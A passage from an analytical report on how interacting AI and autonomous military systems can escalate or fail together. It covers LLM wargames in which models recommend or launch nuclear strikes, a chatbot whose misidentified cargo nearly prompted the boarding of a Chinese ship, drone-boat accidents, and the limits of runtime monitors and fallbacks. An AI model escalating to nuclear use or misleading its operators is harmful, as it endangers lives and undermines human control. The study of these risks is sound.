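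Other designers have found less escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a game in which AI players led two nuclear powers with a bitter border dispute. League and Dawson expected escalation, based on work by Rivera and colleagues and by Payne, but over several turns the players staged nuclear demonstrations and avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They conclude that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from.

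Language may also affect the results. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that all of Payne's simulations were in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, the paper found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese. Developers have since replaced the models that Payne tested, so his percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

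A more basic objection is that no one proposes to let a chatbot decide on nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues reply, much as Shanahan does, that models can still influence the people who decide. That is a good reason to study the models' dispositions, but a weaker reason to take the outcomes of model-against-model games literally, because in practice people would stand between the two systems.

### Small changes that grow or fade

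The clearest measurement of an interaction effect comes from outside military settings. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had a model play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma, choosing in each round whether to cooperate or defect. They described the same strategic character to the model in two ways, one plain and one more descriptive, and measured how much the wording changed the rate of cooperation. The model first played against four scripted opponents, such as one that always cooperates and one that copies the other player's last move, and then against a copy of itself.

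For GPT-5.2, the change in wording shifted cooperation by an average of 27 percentage points against scripted opponents and by 75 points between copies, where cooperation fell from 98% to 23%. The effect between copies was also larger than against scripted opponents for Claude Haiku 4.5 (by 46 points) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (by 29 points), but it was 9 points smaller for DeepSeek-V3.2.

These results weaken the case for predicting how a pair of systems will behave from each one's games against a scripted opponent. The scripted games understated the effect for three models and overstated it for the fourth, so no single correction would work. The comparison is imperfect because both players received the new wording in the games between copies, so the figures combine the models' reactions with the effect of changing a second player. Ye and colleagues also did not pair different models.

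A second experiment simulated a social network of 100 agents and changed only the layout of the agents' descriptions, from bullet points to prose. GPT-5.2 agents chose the same type of action, such as a reply or a repost, 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55% of the time, and the network became less divided by opinion. A test that recorded only the type of action, and not its target, would have found almost no change.

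### The same agents alone and in groups

Sometimes individual results predict the group's result well. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reports on teams of two to ten copies of the same model, which succeed only if every member is right. One model, Sol, was right 96% of the time in teams of ten, and 69% of those teams succeeded. Multiplying 0.96 by itself ten times gives 66%, which leaves little for interaction to explain. Claude Opus 4.8's individual accuracy, however, fell from 89% in teams of two to 15% in teams of ten, a drop that its good results in pairs did not predict.

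A model's answers about a situation don't reliably predict how it will act in it. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) describes a game in which members of a group give up some of their own money to avoid a shared loss. Most models contributed roughly a fair share at every level of risk, including zero. When asked separately, several of them ranked the choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but they kept contributing the same amount in the game. Benchmarks built on single questions, like that of Jensen and colleagues, could miss the same kind of gap between answers and actions. According to the paper, an agent that adapts can also look exactly like one that follows a fixed rule when the group consists of identical copies.

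Even the order of the agents can affect the outcome. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), reordering the same agents in a chain changed the approval rate by up to 59 percentage points for one small model, Llama 3B. A targeting pipeline is also a chain, so results from testing one order may not hold for another.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends running all the agents together, as they will be in use, for many rounds in a closed environment. A force can do this with its own systems, but it needs a stand-in for an adversary's system. A copy of its own model would be the most convenient stand-in, but the results could be misleading. GPT-5.2 played 40 calm turns against itself, but in the same scenario Claude attacked it with nuclear weapons.

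## What accidents, exercises and military testing show

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, automated systems on financial markets drove one another to an outcome that nobody chose. The crash is worth studying closely because exchanges record every order, so investigators could reconstruct the feedback loop almost to the second. Military accidents leave much thinner public records, and most of them are simpler failures.

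### A loop on the stock market

The official account of the 2010 flash crash is the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which the staffs of two US regulators completed that September. An investor was using a program to sell E-Minis, contracts on the future value of the S&P 500 share index. According to a summary of the findings, WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell very quickly, bought the contracts for nine minutes and then sold heavily for three. Their selling raised the volume, so the investor's program sold faster. The high-frequency traders then traded contracts back and forth among themselves for a minute and a half, because too few long-term investors wanted to buy.

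Limiting a program's sales to 9% of trading volume is cautious when high volume means that many people want to buy, but not when the volume comes from programs trading with each other. At 9%, the selling loop could grow by itself only if each contract sold set off more than 11 contracts of trading a minute later. Traders who pass the same contracts around can generate that much trading without any new buyers. But the program was only part of the cause of the crash. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* puts the program's sales at about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 p.m., while all long-term sellers together sold about 80,000 net.

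At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with bringing buyers back. The company had a reason to praise its own safeguard, but the regulators' timeline also shows selling pressure easing and prices recovering right after the pause.

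The selling program did not change, and it kept selling until 2:51 while the market rose. The pause worked because other people had a reason to buy once they had a moment to look at the price. A confrontation between two opposing forces may have no third party with a similar reason to step in. The pause also covered only one product, and a second shortage of buyers, in individual shares, began at about the same time.

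### Patriot batteries in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defense batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Fox News reported that they also appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Two of these 11 engagements were therefore against friendly aircraft, which matches the 18% rate that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

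The outcome depended on the Patriot battery's radar and software, the transponders with which aircraft identify themselves, other sensors in the area, and the crew. US Central Command blamed a faulty transponder on the Tornado and said that the crew had fired in perceived self-defense and within the rules, according to Aerospace Daily & Defense Report. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, conducted the official inquiry and found broader problems. As SpaceNews reported, it concluded that the batteries had too much autonomy, that identification systems performed poorly, and that the forces could not combine the Patriot radar's data with data from other sensors. Testing the aircraft alone could reveal a broken transponder, but not that the battery lacked a good way to check the missing signal against other information. The crews were supposed to provide that check,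 but Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, warned that operators come to trust such automation uncritically.

In a third incident, a battery mistakenly tracked a US fighter, and the fighter bombed a radar in response. Of the three, this incident looks most like the start of a feedback loop, because a false reading led to a real attack. It ended there because the battery and the fighter belonged to the same force. If the fighter had been an adversary's, the radar's owners would have had a real attack to respond to.

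The Patriot of 2003 did not use the kind of machine learning that worries people now, so these cases provide little evidence of how unpredictable modern AI is. They are better evidence of what happens when each part follows its procedures but the parts are poorly linked.

### Drone boats in the 2025 tests

In June 2025, support vessels were towing drone boats out of a Californian harbor to test autonomy software from two companies, L3Harris and Anduril. The boats were part of Replicator, a Pentagon program that was supposed to deliver thousands of drones by that August. Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn’t supposed to be enabled* (2026), an extract from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that an operator on the dock accidentally sent a command that released the safety lock on one boat's autonomous mode. The L3Harris software had a rule to keep the boat 80 meters from all other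 objects, but the boat was still tied to the vessel towing it.

The boat could not obey that rule on a short towline. It sped up, slowed down and swerved from side to side until the towboat capsized and its captain fell into the water. It then turned back toward the capsized boat, for reasons that remain unclear, and another captain steered his vessel into its path. All this took three minutes. L3Harris said the operator was not its employee. The remedies were a physical button to block accidental commands and a clearer display of each boat's mode. Rival companies also agreed to share safety lessons.

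The 80-meter rule is a sensible protection against collisions in open water. It became dangerous because it did not allow for a towline. A test of the software at sea would not have included one, but a hazard analysis might have considered it.

A month later, two boats from different makers, Saronic and BlackSea, collided in a separate Navy test. According to Reuters, one stalled, and while officials were trying to fix a software glitch, the other struck its side and vaulted over its deck. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) described the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind. It is a rare public example of two separately built military drones failing together, but the boats hardly interacted. The stalled boat was adrift and not reacting to anything, so a test with an empty hull in the water could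 have exposed the same weakness.

### A chatbot's error and a Chinese ship

A close call in 2026 involved only one AI system. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program, according to CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). An analyst at a special operations command had prepared the report with the help of a chatbot, which misidentified the cargo. Armed troops were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air before officials looked more closely, according to passages quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026). One of CNN's four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". CNN did not specify what the ship was actually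 carrying, The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) noted, and Central Command did not immediately comment.

The chatbot misled people, and no second AI system reacted to it. Like the fishing fleet in the border example, its error was a false signal that could have died out or grown, depending on how Chinese forces responded to a boarding. It died out because intercepting a ship is slow, which gave people just enough time to check.

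In the same war, an American missile strike in late February killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, says the two central failures investigators found were a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not communicate with each other. How much AI contributed is in dispute. The Patriot inquiry had found a similar problem with sensors two decades earlier. Linking the systems would help in both cases, but errors can also spread through each new link, as the false report about the ship easily did.

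### Testing systems together

Testers usually begin in simulation, where they can run many encounters cheaply, and then test a few combinations in live trials and exercises. They can't test every combination, and choosing which ones to test is difficult. CNAS's *Lessons in Learning* (2025), by Josh Wallin, suggests starting from operational concepts, the military's plans for how it will fight. If two systems appear in the same plan, their developers should work together early, and testers should later certify that the systems are compatible enough. This leaves far fewer pairs to test, but it misses combinations that operators improvise.

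Wallin also wants developers to use common simulation tools. An engineer who designs a drone in the same simulated airspace as the systems it will later fly near will run into many of the conflicts before anyone builds hardware, even if the companies never coordinate directly. He treats interoperability as a matter of degree.

His main example is fictional and set in 2035. A commander sends two drones from different manufacturers to destroy what appears to be an enemy tank. One drone classifies the target as a tank, and the other classifies it with equal confidence as a friendly personnel carrier. Jamming prevents them from contacting a human, and their batteries are running low. Even if the drones can exchange messages, they may have no way to settle the disagreement.

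An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on the rule for settling it. Suppose each drone mistakes a friendly vehicle for an enemy 2% of the time and recognizes a real tank 90% of the time, and that the drones' errors are independent.

| Rule | Friendly vehicle attacked | Real tank attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Either drone may attack on its own judgment | 4% | 99% |
| Both drones must agree | 0.04% | 81% |

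If nobody sets a rule, each drone will probably attack independently, and the pair will attack friendly vehicles about twice as often as either drone did when tested alone. Requiring both drones to agree on a target makes such attacks a hundred times rarer but lets more tanks escape. The benefit would shrink if the two manufacturers had trained their software on similar images, because the drones would then tend to make the same mistakes.

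This is why Wallin argues for standards of behavior as well as standards of communication. Existing technical standards mostly cover how machines exchange data. Human crews also learn common procedures, such as who gives way and who may fire into which area, and he thinks autonomous systems need an equivalent. Developers would have to agree on these procedures before testing, because testers need them to judge whether two drones resolved a disagreement correctly.

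Allies face the same problem, complicated by legal differences. Each country writes its own rules about when a machine may attack and when it must ask a human, so one drone in a coalition formation might fire at a contact while its neighbor holds back, as Global Security Review points out. Adversaries could look for such differences and exploit them. Vocabulary is also a problem, and according to an article in War on the Rocks, people already spend considerable effort dealing with ambiguity between layers of autonomy when partners integrate their systems.

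The main US policy on autonomous weapons, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires rigorous verification and testing and a review by senior officials to minimize unintended attacks. The January 2023 version also requires weapons to function as anticipated in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt. A realistic trial should include other autonomous systems, so the directive gives testers grounds to ask for them. But it doesn't specify which ones, and the senior officials review a particular weapon rather than the mix of weapons in a future battle.

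### Faster deployment

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy to speed up the military's use of AI and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Moving faster doesn't have to mean testing less. In a 2025 CNAS report, Wallin called for agile, repeated testing that keeps pace with the technology. But in May 2025, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing, which makes such testing harder.

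AI is spreading fastest in target selection. The war with Iran was the first in which the US military used AI at scale to select targets, which numbered in the thousands, according to press reports relayed by The Decoder. Autonomous vehicles that coordinate with each other are further behind. Replicator delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline instead of thousands, and Manson writes that its creators were not yet comfortable arming an uncrewed vessel or expecting one to coordinate with others. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks that still hinder the Pentagon's plans.

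The war in Ukraine gives some idea of how many machines to expect once those bottlenecks ease. Drones fly roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Humans still steer many of them, so for now the figure is better evidence of how many machines share a battlefield than of how often their software interacts.

### Monitoring systems while they run

When testers have not tried a combination, the remaining protection is runtime monitoring, which the US commission also recommended. A monitor measures something about the system, such as its position, speed or number of launches. If the measurement crosses the limit of acceptable behavior, control passes to a fallback, usually something simple that engineers have tested thoroughly, such as stopping, returning to base or holding fire until a human decides. As long as the monitor and the fallback are reliable,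 nobody has to understand the complicated software completely.

Monitoring each system separately can miss unwanted group behavior, because every system may stay within its own limits. Suppose ten patrol bases may each launch up to four extra drones without approval. If every base launches four in response to the same radar contact, 40 extra drones take off and no monitor reacts. A monitor for the whole force would catch this, but it needs data links to every base, and jamming may cut them in a crisis.

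What a monitor measures matters as much. In the border example after the software update, the surplus of drones grows by 10% on each round trip. A monitor that blocks any single increase of more than 25% would never act, however large the surplus became. A cap on the total would stop the growth, as would a rule that triggers after several increases in a row, but someone has to think of a feedback loop beforehand to write either rule.

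Fallbacks bring their own risks. A machine that stops can get in the way of others, as the drone boat that stalled in July 2025 did for the next one. Keeping a distance can be dangerous when a towline connects two vessels. Between opposing forces, a fallback may also look hostile. A warship that loses contact with its escorts might switch on its fire-control radar to protect itself, and the other side could read this as preparation for an attack, much as the American fighter did in 2003 when a Patriot was tracking it. Drones that return to a common assembly point after losing their links could look as if they are massing. Testers should therefore try each fallback against a stand-in for the adversary's system to see how that system would interpret it.

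### Measures between adversaries

Since adversaries will not test their systems together, governments have to rely on communication and rules. Washington and Moscow set up the first hotline between capitals in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Hotlines help if a crisis unfolds over hours or days and the other side answers. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary.

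Rules of behavior can work without the parties talking to each other. In 2014, the US and Chinese navies accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which covers signals and safe distances between ships but was written for crewed ships. A 2024 CNAS report by Thomas Shugart proposes confidence-building measures for uncrewed systems to prevent incidents that could inflame tensions between the two countries. An agreement between two parties may be easier to reach, while one among like-minded states could create "islands" of common practice that influence others. Shugart wants the US and its allies to adopt the measures even if China does not agree to or abide by them, according to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024).

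A force that makes its own drones more predictable removes one source of false alarms, whatever the other side does. But the other side's drones may still be unpredictable, and an adversary that knows the rules the force's drones follow could exploit them, for instance by crowding a drone that always gives way.

The usual objection to agreements on military AI, that nobody can verify compliance, applies much more to some promises than to others. Each side can measure how close the other's drone boats come to its ships, and can record and protest violations, but it cannot see whether software or an officer ordered the approach. Compliance with the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons is harder still to check, since a launch system with a human in charge and one without may look identical from outside. Even years of visible compliance by an adversary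 offer limited assurance, because a software update can change how its systems behave overnight without any change to the hardware that satellites or inspectors could see.
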